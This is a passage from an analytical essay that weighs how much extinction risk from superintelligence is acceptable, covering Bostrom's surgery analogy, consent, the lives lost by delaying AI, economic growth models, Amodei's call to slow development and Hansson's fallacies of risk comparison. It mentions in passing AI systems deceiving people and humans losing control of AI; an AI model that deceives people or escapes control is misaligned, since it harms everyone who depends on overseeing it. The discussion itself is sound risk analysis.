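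This history partly supports Bostrom. Surgeons improved the operation partly by performing it, and a complete halt might have delayed a treatment that later saved many thousands of people. But surgeons could use what they learned from each death to treat later patients. If superintelligence killed everyone at its first launch, nobody would be left to improve the method. The surgeons also paused only after most of their patients had died, which is too late for a risk that everyone shares.

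### When the patient is everyone

Häggström calls Bostrom's failure to discuss consent shockingly elitist. He rejects giving each individual a veto, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom answered a similar objection on the forum LessWrong, where he had posted the paper. He said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. He added that the same analysis could inform whoever decides about AI, and that the decision process is unlikely to be fully legitimate in any case. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery analogy remains incomplete because the patient's permission separates surgery from assault.

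Majority approval would be a political form of consent, which is weaker than the medical kind. A majority vote does not permit surgeons to operate on someone without that person's consent. Medicine's closest equivalent is research on emergency patients who are unable to consent. American rules have allowed some of this research since 1996 if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patients themselves might benefit. Researchers must also consult the communities where the study will take place and announce it publicly. Unlike those patients, most people alive today are in no immediate danger and could be asked for their consent.

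People of different ages would probably disagree about how much risk to accept, even if they cared only about their own survival. If superintelligence added 20 years to each life, the break-even risk of death would be 25% for a 20-year-old with 60 years left and 69% for an 80-year-old with nine years left. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore lengthen the older person's expected life and shorten the younger one's. Patients can each decide whether to have surgery, but nobody can opt out of a worldwide launch.

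Many people might refuse the gamble whatever the arithmetic showed. Häggström thinks an average person would be incredulous if asked to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to override such preferences on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests. He has no survey to support his guess, but Bostrom's evidence about how people value extra years is not much better here, because it comes from studies of ordinary lifespans.

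Bostrom suspects that much of people's concern for others cancels out. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier one for their parents. This is plausible for delays of a few years but less convincing for extinction, which would kill the parents and the grandchildren together.

### Future generations and the death of a species

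Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view and leaves an analysis that includes all possible future people for later work. This choice greatly affects how long it is best to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait in his simplest model is 9.4 years, which gives the average person about 910 more years of life and leaves an 18.6% risk of extinction. Waiting 20 years would cut that risk to 6% but reduce the average gain by about a tenth, to about 813 years. Someone who would accept that loss to lower the risk of extinction should therefore wait roughly twice as long.

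Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, an argument in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Bostrom told critics on the forum that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He also observed that governments spend far more on people alive now than on distant generations. His title mentions "existing people", and the paper states this restriction clearly. But the abstract's first sentence says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and readers who remember only that sentence will miss the restriction.

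Another forum critic focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the first model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The critic argued that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, since the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

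Bostrom replied that the first model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a risk of up to 97% is "acceptable". The model does not account for how the gains are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Even a lottery that gave everyone equal chances would leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

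The point about equal outcomes is somewhat persuasive, but the distinction between killing and allowing does little to help a developer, because a company that launched a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would be imposing the risk itself. The critic also noted that the objection applies to the later models at whatever risk remains at launch. At a 20.6% risk, the equivalent bargain would mean killing about 1.7 billion people so that the rest could live longer.

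A launch that killed nobody could also benefit very few people. Suppose only 1% of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their present 40. Average life expectancy would rise to 53.6 years, so the break-even risk would still be 25%. But the other 99% would gain nothing, and any risk would shorten their life expectancy, so they should refuse the launch even if it would raise the average.

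### Longer life by other means

A patient has less reason to accept a dangerous operation if a safer treatment is on its way. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing without superintelligence could justify delaying superintelligence for much longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit.

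A forum critic objected that Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough in longevity research is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason to pause late. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that the benefits of virus experiments don't count if a safer method could provide them. If the same applies to AI, Bostrom's point could equally be a reason never to develop AI further than necessary.

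In the first model, if ordinary medical research raised the average remaining life from 40 to 100 years, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 93%. In the simplest timing model, where safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the same change would lower the risk at which to launch from 18.6% to about 8%. The results differ because the first model assumes that people must launch now or never, which rules out waiting, the option cautious patients usually take.

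The benefits are also more certain in the models than in reality. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. But a company could keep control of its system and still fail to cure ageing, or cure it only for people who could pay. The worst outcome in the models is immediate death, but some forum critics thought the real worst outcome might be worse than death, for instance if a few people used superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently. A bypass patient can ask how the surgeon's previous patients fared, but there are no earlier cases of building superintelligence to learn from.

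## Lives lost if AI's benefits are delayed

About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths, slowing AI development to make it safer would lower the chance of extinction, but more people would die of disease and ageing in the meantime.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out this kind of reasoning in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They used "target risk" for the danger a policy aims to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger the policy creates or increases. They wanted decision-makers to compare the two, ask who bears each, and look for options that reduce both.

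Slow drug approval is the standard example of delay causing deaths. When a regulator holds back a good drug, patients die without knowing that it could have saved them, so they are harder to see than the victims of a dangerous drug that was approved. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew the tablets. In 1960 and 1961 an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere. These cases are a good reason to count the victims of delay, but they don't justify assuming that faster approval saves more lives.

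The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, applied the argument to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". He may be right that a slowdown would lead to deaths, but it could still prevent more deaths than it caused.

### The cost of one year

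If superintelligence ended all death as soon as it launched, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths, or about 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Counting only those people, the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. If AI prevented only some deaths, the required cut would be proportionally smaller.

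The table shows how the result of a one-year delay depends on the share of deaths AI would prevent and on how much the delay reduces extinction risk. The last three columns give expected lives saved minus expected lives lost.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Break-even cut in risk | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 points | −54 million | +20 million | +348 million |
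| Half | 0.38 points | −23 million | +51 million | +379 million |
| A tenth | 0.076 points | +2 million | +76 million | +404 million |
| A hundredth | 0.0076 points | +8 million | +81 million | +409 million |

A delay that cut the risk by a tenth would save lives in every row of the table if the risk is 10%, as Hubinger's estimate suggests. If the risk is 1%, such a delay would save lives only if AI would prevent fewer than about 13% of deaths.

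Some of the people who die during a delay might have died in the launch anyway. Allowing for this, as Bostrom does, slightly lowers the number of lives lost by waiting. If a 20% risk of extinction remains after the delay, the break-even cut in the top row falls from 0.76 to 0.6 points.

Like micromorts, the table counts every death equally. Equal counting is reasonable if AI would give everyone a very long future, but less reasonable if it only cured the diseases of old age. If each person AI saved gained ten years, while the average person alive has forty left, the break-even cut would be a quarter as large.

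The same arithmetic can convert a risk limit into an equivalent delay. The 2% risk that Aaronson might accept for answers to humanity's greatest questions equals about 160 million expected deaths, according to AI Impacts. About that many people die worldwide in just over two and a half years. Aaronson was weighing the risk against knowledge alone, so his limit could be higher if AI also cured diseases.

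Much stricter limits are hard to defend on these assumptions. Reducing the risk from 1 in a million to Russell's 1 in 100 million would save about 8,100 expected lives, roughly the number of people who die worldwide in 70 minutes. Someone who counts only living people and expects AI to end all death should therefore not wait more than 70 minutes for the extra safety. A defender of Russell's limit would have to doubt the benefits, argue that nobody may impose the risk without consent, or count future generations.

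### Counting everyone who might live

Bostrom counted future generations in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), more than twenty years before he compared superintelligence to risky surgery. He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the surrounding group of galaxies and ran human minds on computers powered by the stars. By his estimate, about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for each century of delay, or 10²⁹ every second.

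Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the possible future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion-year future is ten million years, and Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

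By the same reasoning, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by one part in a billion, about 7.6 million times less than the cut needed when only living people count. Even if civilisation could expect to last only another 1,000 years, a one-year delay would break even with a cut of 0.1 percentage points, still much less than 0.76.

The argument assumes that failing to create happy people is a loss comparable to letting existing people die. People with a person-affecting view reject this, and Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that they have more reason to want faster technological development.

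### If AI could lower other risks

People who care about future generations may still want AI soon if it could protect humanity from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks, and the only aim is for humanity to survive. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The two are equal when the risk from AI has fallen to

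h ÷ (h + r)

where h is the yearly risk from everything else and r is the rate at which the risk from AI falls.

Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at about one in six in total and one in ten from AI. The other dangers therefore carry a risk of about 7% a century, or 0.08% a year. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 0.7%. Reaching that level from 10% would take 25 years, during which the other dangers would carry a total risk of about 2%.

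A government that cared mainly about its own country might launch much earlier. If it thought its country had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would launch once the AI risk fell to 8.7%, after little more than a year. Better safety methods could increase the danger to everyone by making AI just safe enough for such a government to launch it.

The calculation makes assumptions that favour AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner point out that AI might design vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament, but might also help people make deadly pathogens or escalate a nuclear crisis. They also think the risk from uncontrolled AI is several orders of magnitude larger than the background risk that AI might remove. That is true for the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimates the other man-made risks together are almost as large as the risk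 from AI. AI's protective value therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risks from weapons and engineered diseases.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general argument for speed. If each level of technology carries some yearly risk, faster progress means fewer years spent at the dangerous levels. For example, a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 4.9% over fifty years, but if progress were twice as fast, the danger would last twenty-five years and the total would be 2.5%. Growth can also make people willing to spend more on safety, because richer people have more to lose and can give up some consumption more easily. Stopping technological progress permanently would leave the yearly risk in place until a catastrophe eventually occurred.

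This argument works only if the danger eventually falls towards zero and if progress speeds up in every technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up both. Similarly, slowing the growth of AI capabilities while safety research continues could be safer than speeding up both. Their result is also ambiguous when the danger comes from the act of developing a technology. For example, if building superintelligence carries a fixed 10% risk, building it five years earlier would not reduce that risk.

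### How much risk the growth models allow

Economists have also compared extinction risk with the wealth AI might create. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. In his model, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the current figure is roughly 6 years.

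The value of life rises as people get richer, and how quickly depends on the curvature of utility, a measure of how fast additional consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then stop using the AI when the value of life reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Consumption would have to rise 55-fold first, which would take 40 years and carry a 33% risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, a 57% rise is enough, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the growth rate divided by the risk would be 5, already below the current value of life, so people should never use it at either curvature.

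Jones then considers a one-off risk at launch. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if growth would otherwise be 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year.

| Curvature | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives unlimited consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

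If the curvature is above 1, wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, so even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk at a curvature of 2 or 3. But people can enjoy each extra year of life as much as the last, so Jones finds that AI's medical benefits could justify far more risk than its economic ones.

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion about wealth. They assume a curvature of 1.5, a 3% yearly discount rate, and growth that rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, a planner who wanted the best for humanity would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. The limit is 45% at a curvature of 1 and about 0.001% at a curvature of 2. They also find that an AI certain to destroy humanity eventually would be worth building only if it did so at least 196 years after taking control.

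The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to bare subsistence, at which life has no value in their model. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a curvature of 1.5, people would then have more than 99.5% of the highest possible wellbeing, so unlimited wealth could add less than half a percent. A year of life would be worth over 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in the American data that Jones uses. Using Jones's value of life but keeping Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

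Jones's calibration is the more realistic of the two, but it is based on how people value small risks to themselves, which may be a poor guide to how they value humanity's survival. Jones's model, like Bostrom's first, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would instinctively favor a stricter limit. Growiec and Prettner add that the few people who will probably decide whether to launch appear unusually willing to gamble. A low curvature may describe those people better than it describes the public.

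In both models, the choice is between launching AI and never having it, which explains an apparent conflict between Jones and *Astronomical Waste*. If AI doubled the length of every future life and the number of births stayed the same, there would eventually be twice as many people alive at any time. Jones points out that someone who valued all future lives equally would then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But if the alternative were launching a safer system ten years later, nearly all future people would still get their longer lives.

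Jones says it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall, and that his limits apply once it can no longer fall. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, includes the option of a pause. After its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the results showed pausing was optimal in some cases.

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Another way to lower the risk is to spend more on safety research, which need not delay AI's benefits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. For comparison, during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

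In his main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next decade. Research can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is tiny or research does little to reduce it. These estimates do not count future generations.

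Nobody has measured how much safety a given amount of money buys, so these percentages are rough. If spending could reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, as in the main case, it might be better than waiting. Assuming AI would end all death, a delay that achieved the same reduction would save lives overall only if it lasted less than about five months. But spending cannot replace all waiting, because researchers may need to study one generation of models before they know how to make the next one safe.

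### "An extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down, which would delay its benefits. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he also wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on making AI follow human intentions could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

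Suppose the more advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths. A two-year delay would then lead to 62 million more deaths, so it would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. If the risk starts at Hubinger's 10%, that means removing about a thirteenth of it. If "greatly reduce" means halving that risk, the delay would prevent more than six times as many expected deaths as it caused. But if the risk starts at only 1%, two years of work would have to remove three-quarters of it to break even.

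These sums may overstate what people would lose. Anyone who dies during the delay loses AI's benefits entirely, but everyone else still gets them later. A year's delay pushes back every stage of a gradual rollout, so rolling AI out gradually does not by itself reduce the loss. But more of the people who lose out may then be people not yet born, whom a person-affecting view excludes. If clinical trials take longer than finding new drugs, a year's delay in AI might delay cures by less than a year.

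Less capable AI could provide some of the benefits during a slowdown. Companies already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins and search for drugs, and Amodei's proposal would not stop this work or the training of new models. If such systems could achieve half of the medical gains, delaying more powerful ones would lead to half as many lives lost. Using less capable AI is the kind of option Graham and Wiener recommended, because it reduces deaths from disease without adding the full danger of superintelligence.

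It is harder to judge how much a delay would improve safety. Amodei argues that current models are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he thinks the models of 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. This supports pausing late, as Bostrom also recommends, but it doesn't show that two years will be enough.

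Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) responds to Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. A ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million deaths if AI would have ended all death. The delay could save lives overall if it removed nearly all of a 10% extinction risk, equivalent to 820 million expected deaths. If the risk were 5%, the delay would save lives overall only if AI would have prevented fewer than about two-thirds of deaths.

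These calculations all assume that the whole world delays AI. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If one company slowed down while its rivals continued, the world might get the cures almost as soon, so few people would die because of the delay. But the slowdown would also do little to reduce the danger unless the company used the time to find safety methods that its rivals then adopted.

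## When accepting one risk justifies accepting another

Most comparisons between AI and an older risk rely on the same inference. In full, it has three premises:

1. People accepted risk X.
2. Risk Y is no worse than X in any relevant respect.
3. People should treat like risks alike.

Therefore people should accept risk Y.

Few people state this argument in full. In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) named ten common mistakes in public arguments about danger. The first, the "sheer size fallacy", is a shortened version of the argument: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk, so people should accept Y. Judith Curry (2013) reprinted long excerpts from the essay in a blog post of the same name. In one example, someone defends a chemical by pointing out that lightning is more dangerous, but refusing the chemical would not expose anyone to more lightning. Hansson says comparing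 two risks can directly guide a decision only if they belong to alternatives in that decision, such as two pesticides for the same crop.

He also names the converse fallacy of refusing a risk because it is larger than one people already refuse. Patients sensibly choose bypass surgery, though it is far more likely to kill them than an airliner that regulators would ground. So the gap between AI's risk and Russell's limit does not by itself show that people should refuse AI. Russell also needs to show that AI's benefits do not justify the extra risk, or that nobody may impose that risk without consent.

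### Whether anyone accepted the first risk

When a bypass patient hears the odds and agrees to the operation, that choice is good evidence that the patient found the risk acceptable. Three other risks don't provide good evidence that the people exposed to them found them acceptable. People endured supervolcano risk because they could do nothing about it. Governments imposed the risk of nuclear deterrence on their own citizens and on countries without nuclear weapons. The risk from altered viruses went largely unnoticed because officials funded the research without knowing how dangerous it was. Climate targets are stronger evidence than these three but weaker than the patient's choice, since governments negotiated them openly but the most vulnerable countries wanted stricter ones.

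People can fail to object to a risk without having accepted it. Kent observes that Compton's figure of three in a million apparently did not worry readers of *American Weekly* in 1959, since no controversy followed. But the test had taken place almost fourteen years earlier, so readers could no longer refuse the risk.

Unnoticed risks can also be large. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It causes five extra cases, but the number of cases in a group that size typically varies by nine or ten by chance, so a study of the group could not detect the effect. By his rule of thumb, a substance could add a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of death from a common disease without researchers being able to tell. Most proposed limits for lethal risks are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, so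 people may live with a risk up to 10,000 times higher than a limit they would support.

Even when people do accept a risk, that doesn't prove they were right to. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette therefore objects to revealed preference, which infers what a society ought to tolerate from what it has tolerated. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991) she adds a dilemma about consent. People who are well informed and free to refuse a dangerous job are the least likely to take it, so the people who do take it are often those least able to give valid consent, and their choice partly reflects how few alternatives they had.

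A defender of precedent can reply that a practice deserves some weight if people have debated and revised it for decades. That argument is reasonable for road safety, where voters can see the deaths and change the rules, but much less convincing for a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

Hansson also lists the fallacy of naturalness, which treats being natural as a reason to accept something. Radiation policy generally avoids this mistake. The average person receives about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources, while the international limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year from regulated artificial sources, excluding medical treatment. If natural exposure justified an equal artificial dose, the limit would be more than twice as high. The physicist Wade Allison used background radiation as one argument for drastically higher limits. Hansson calls that argument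 fallacious in *Radiation protection*. Natural radiation can itself be harmful. Radon gas, its largest source, causes lung cancer, and governments encourage people to ventilate their houses to remove it.

### What makes two risks alike

Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks. An option combines a risk with benefits and other drawbacks, and people choose it over the alternatives. A patient might reasonably choose an operation with a 2% risk of death. If an equally effective drug with a 0.1% risk then became available, the operation would no longer be acceptable, even though its risk had not changed. So no single level of risk is acceptable for everything.

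Fischhoff and his colleagues used the term "bootstrapping" for methods that take past or natural risks as standards for new ones. These methods draw on long experience, but they assume that earlier choices were good and that conditions have not changed much since.

The second premise is therefore very demanding. Two risks can have the same probability and still differ in many ways that matter:

| Relevant respect | A comparison that overlooks it |
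|---|---|
| Period | 10% in a decade and 1 in 30 in a century |
| Worst outcome | Scattered road deaths and the death of everyone at once |
| Who bears the risk and who gains | A surgical patient and someone living near a virus laboratory |
| Consent | A skydiver and a passer-by |
| Benefits | A physics experiment and a cure for cancer |
| Alternatives | A virus experiment and a safer study that answers the same question |
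| Chance to correct mistakes | Missing a climate target by 0.1°C and losing control of an AI system |
| Evidence | The tested failure rate of an aircraft part and a p(doom) |
| Effect on the total risk | A reactor that replaces an older one and a reactor built beside it |

Hansson later examined the problems that arise when analysts weigh risks against each other without considering benefits, according to *New article* (2017), an announcement from his university, KTH. These problems can arise in any risk-risk tradeoff. For example, comparing only the risks would count against a medicine that replaces one disease with a slightly greater chance of another, even if it also relieves severe pain.

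Multiplying probabilities by deaths does not capture all these differences either. Hansson describes a gas leak at a factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still release the gas, to avoid treating the repairman unfairly. Many people would reject that choice, since it would probably kill about nine more people. But even someone who only hesitates accepts that the distribution of a risk matters as well as its size.

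Hansson would start with each person's right not to be endangered by others, then ask what can override it. If a larger total benefit were enough to override it, a company could endanger one person to enrich another. If every risk had to benefit the person who bears it, nobody could drive, because a stranger's journey endangers you, usually without benefiting you. Requiring everyone's actual consent would also prevent driving, since each person could veto everyone else's plans.

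His solution is to judge whole systems of risk. Other people are allowed to endanger you by driving if you are allowed to drive too and you benefit from the arrangement overall. He adds that the system must be fair, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to one class of people, as long as they were slightly better off than they would be outside it.

Hansson's rule explains why people can accept driving without consenting to each car. It fits extinction risk less well. Someone who loses from one part of a fair system can gain from another, but extinction ends the whole system. An AI developer could still argue that its product would make people better off on average. To satisfy the rule, it would have to show that each person can expect to benefit and that everyone gets a fair share of the gains. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and does not say how to measure a fair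 share.

### Consistency can mean reducing the older risk

If X and Y are alike, people can treat them alike by accepting both or by refusing both, so the third premise does not establish which they should do. If driving should be several times safer, as people told researchers, then so should an equally dangerous AI system.

The inference therefore also depends on the assumption that people should leave X as it is. This is sometimes true. For example, a hospital may have no way to make an operation safer, and its patients may still be glad to have it. But deterrence is a poor example, because governments have failed to use cheap ways of reducing the danger.

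Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, rejects the idea that one risk standard should apply across society. Road safety is connected with town planning, and breast screening with the organisation of preventive medicine, so he thinks a uniform calculation would be insensitive to each field's concerns and incompatible with democratic decision-making. This is a good objection to using one number for everything, but it is weaker when two technologies could each cause human extinction, because the harm is the same whichever causes it.

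### How small allowances add up

If people accept one risk because it is no worse than another they already accept, someone can use the same argument for a third risk, then a fourth. Each risk may be small, but everyone bears all of them. Shrader-Frechette calls this the contributors' dilemma: regulators approve many exposures to cancer-causing substances because each is below a limit, although together they may be harmful.

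If governments allowed one new technology to impose an extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the upper limit for natural risk, it would add about 0.1% over a century. The table shows the combined risk if they let more technologies each impose this much, assuming the risks are independent.

| Technologies with this allowance | Total risk over 100 years | Total risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
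| 1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 11% | 68% |

Radiation regulators deal with this by limiting the total. The 1 millisievert limit covers a person's combined exposure from the sources it applies to, and British regulators allow a single new source to contribute at most 0.3 millisieverts. An extinction limit could work the same way, but someone would have to divide it among all the technologies that might cause extinction, including those not yet invented. Otherwise the first developers could use up the whole allowance.

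*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on LessWrong, draws the stronger conclusion that people should refuse extinction risks now, even when there is a good reason to accept one. It argues that if people accept such a risk whenever someone offers a good reason, they will keep doing so until one of the risks kills everyone, because they can always postpone refusing. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round, where the chance of surviving would be about 1 in 83 million.

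The argument assumes that later risks don't shrink quickly. If humanity accepted a 10% risk and each later risk were half the one before, the total risk would never exceed about 19%. People could also set a strict limit on the total, so that accepting one risk wouldn't commit them to accepting the next. But the post is right that reviewing each proposal separately doesn't limit the total.

The author allows two exceptions. A risk from AI could be worth taking if AI lowered the overall risk of extinction, or if the alternative were worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by a brutal world government. A commenter adds that successful AI might make the world permanently safe, so that no more such risks would be needed. That would be a strong reason to accept one last risk, but the developers of several technologies could each make the same claim about their own.

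### Surviving a gamble doesn't justify it

People also defend a risk by pointing out that nothing went wrong. Hansson's counterexample is an engineer who sends one very heavy load across a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, although she could have reinforced it first. The bridge holds, but few people would say she made the right decision. Whether her choice was reasonable depends on what she knew when she made it, and she did not yet know the result.

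A good result can still be evidence about the size of the risk, though a single success is weak evidence and repeated successes are informative when the conditions stay the same. Suppose an inspector thinks the bridge is equally likely to have a 1% or a 50% chance of collapsing under each load. After one safe crossing, the probability that it is the dangerous kind falls only from 50% to about 34%. After seven, it falls below 1%, if the crossings do not weaken the bridge.

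Before it lost *Challenger*, NASA accepted a risk because earlier flights had survived it. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights, and the shuttles had returned safely. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. In January 1986 a seal failed, and seven astronauts died. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. The erosion was a warning, as a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam would be if it appeared under a load the beam was meant to carry easily.

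The Trinity test was defensible because physicists had a good argument that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Without that argument, the test would have been reckless even though the atmosphere did not ignite. The peaceful outcome of the Cuban missile crisis does not by itself justify Kennedy's handling of it, because even at the odds of war he gave, a bad gamble could easily have ended in peace.

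### The case for comparing anyway

These objections could leave regulators with no way to choose a limit. No experiment can show that an acceptable risk is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 10,000. Most proposed limits are based partly on what people already accept, so without comparisons they would be largely arbitrary. Kent warns that when scientists call a risk low without an existing threshold, the public may reasonably suspect them of defending a decision they have already made. He recommends agreeing on limits beforehand, which would avoid this.

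Inconsistent standards also lead to avoidable deaths. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 American life-saving measures, which together cost about $21 billion and prevented about 57,000 deaths a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented about 60,000 more. They could find this only by comparing unrelated risks.

Hansson accepts part of this argument. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, they will almost certainly save lives, because crashes are so numerous that luck averages out. The argument is weaker for rare events. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing fifty people has half the expected deaths of a 1 in 10 chance of killing one (0.05 instead of 0.1). Always choosing the first risk would save about 500 lives over 10,000 such decisions, but in a single decision it could kill fifty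 people instead of at most one. Hansson points out that no number of other decisions can average out a nuclear war. The same is true of extinction, so a regulator needs some other reason to rely on expected deaths when judging extinction risks.

Even a rough comparison can reveal a gap in risk between two industries that is too large for errors in the estimates to explain. The more dangerous industry could have a good reason for the gap, such as much larger benefits, but it should have to give one.

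A comparison can show how large a risk is without settling whether the risk is acceptable. In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, Peter Sandman (1993) asks anyone about to make a comparison to consider whether the data on both risks are reliable, whether they want to clarify the risk's size or embarrass opponents, and whether the comparison is meant to pre-empt the decision about acceptability. For example, a company could truthfully tell people that a danger is about as likely to kill them as a road crash, then let them decide whether to accept it.

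### When the inference holds

Accepting X is a good reason to accept Y if all of these conditions hold:

1. The people at risk from Y accepted X, knew roughly how dangerous it was, and could have refused.
2. Y is no more dangerous than X over the same period, both for each person and in the worst case, even after allowing for errors in the estimates.
3. Y gives those people at least as much benefit, fairly shared, and is no harder to reverse.
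4. Nobody has a safer way to provide the benefit at a reasonable cost, including by improving X.
5. Y replaces X, or the two together stay within a limit on the total risk.

Suppose the residents of a town below a dam voted to keep it after engineers told them there was a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an operator opening the floodgates by mistake and drowning about 100 people. The owner now wants to replace the operators with an AI controller and estimates the new risk at 1 in 200,000 a year. Expected deaths would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005 a year, and the residents would keep the same water and electricity.

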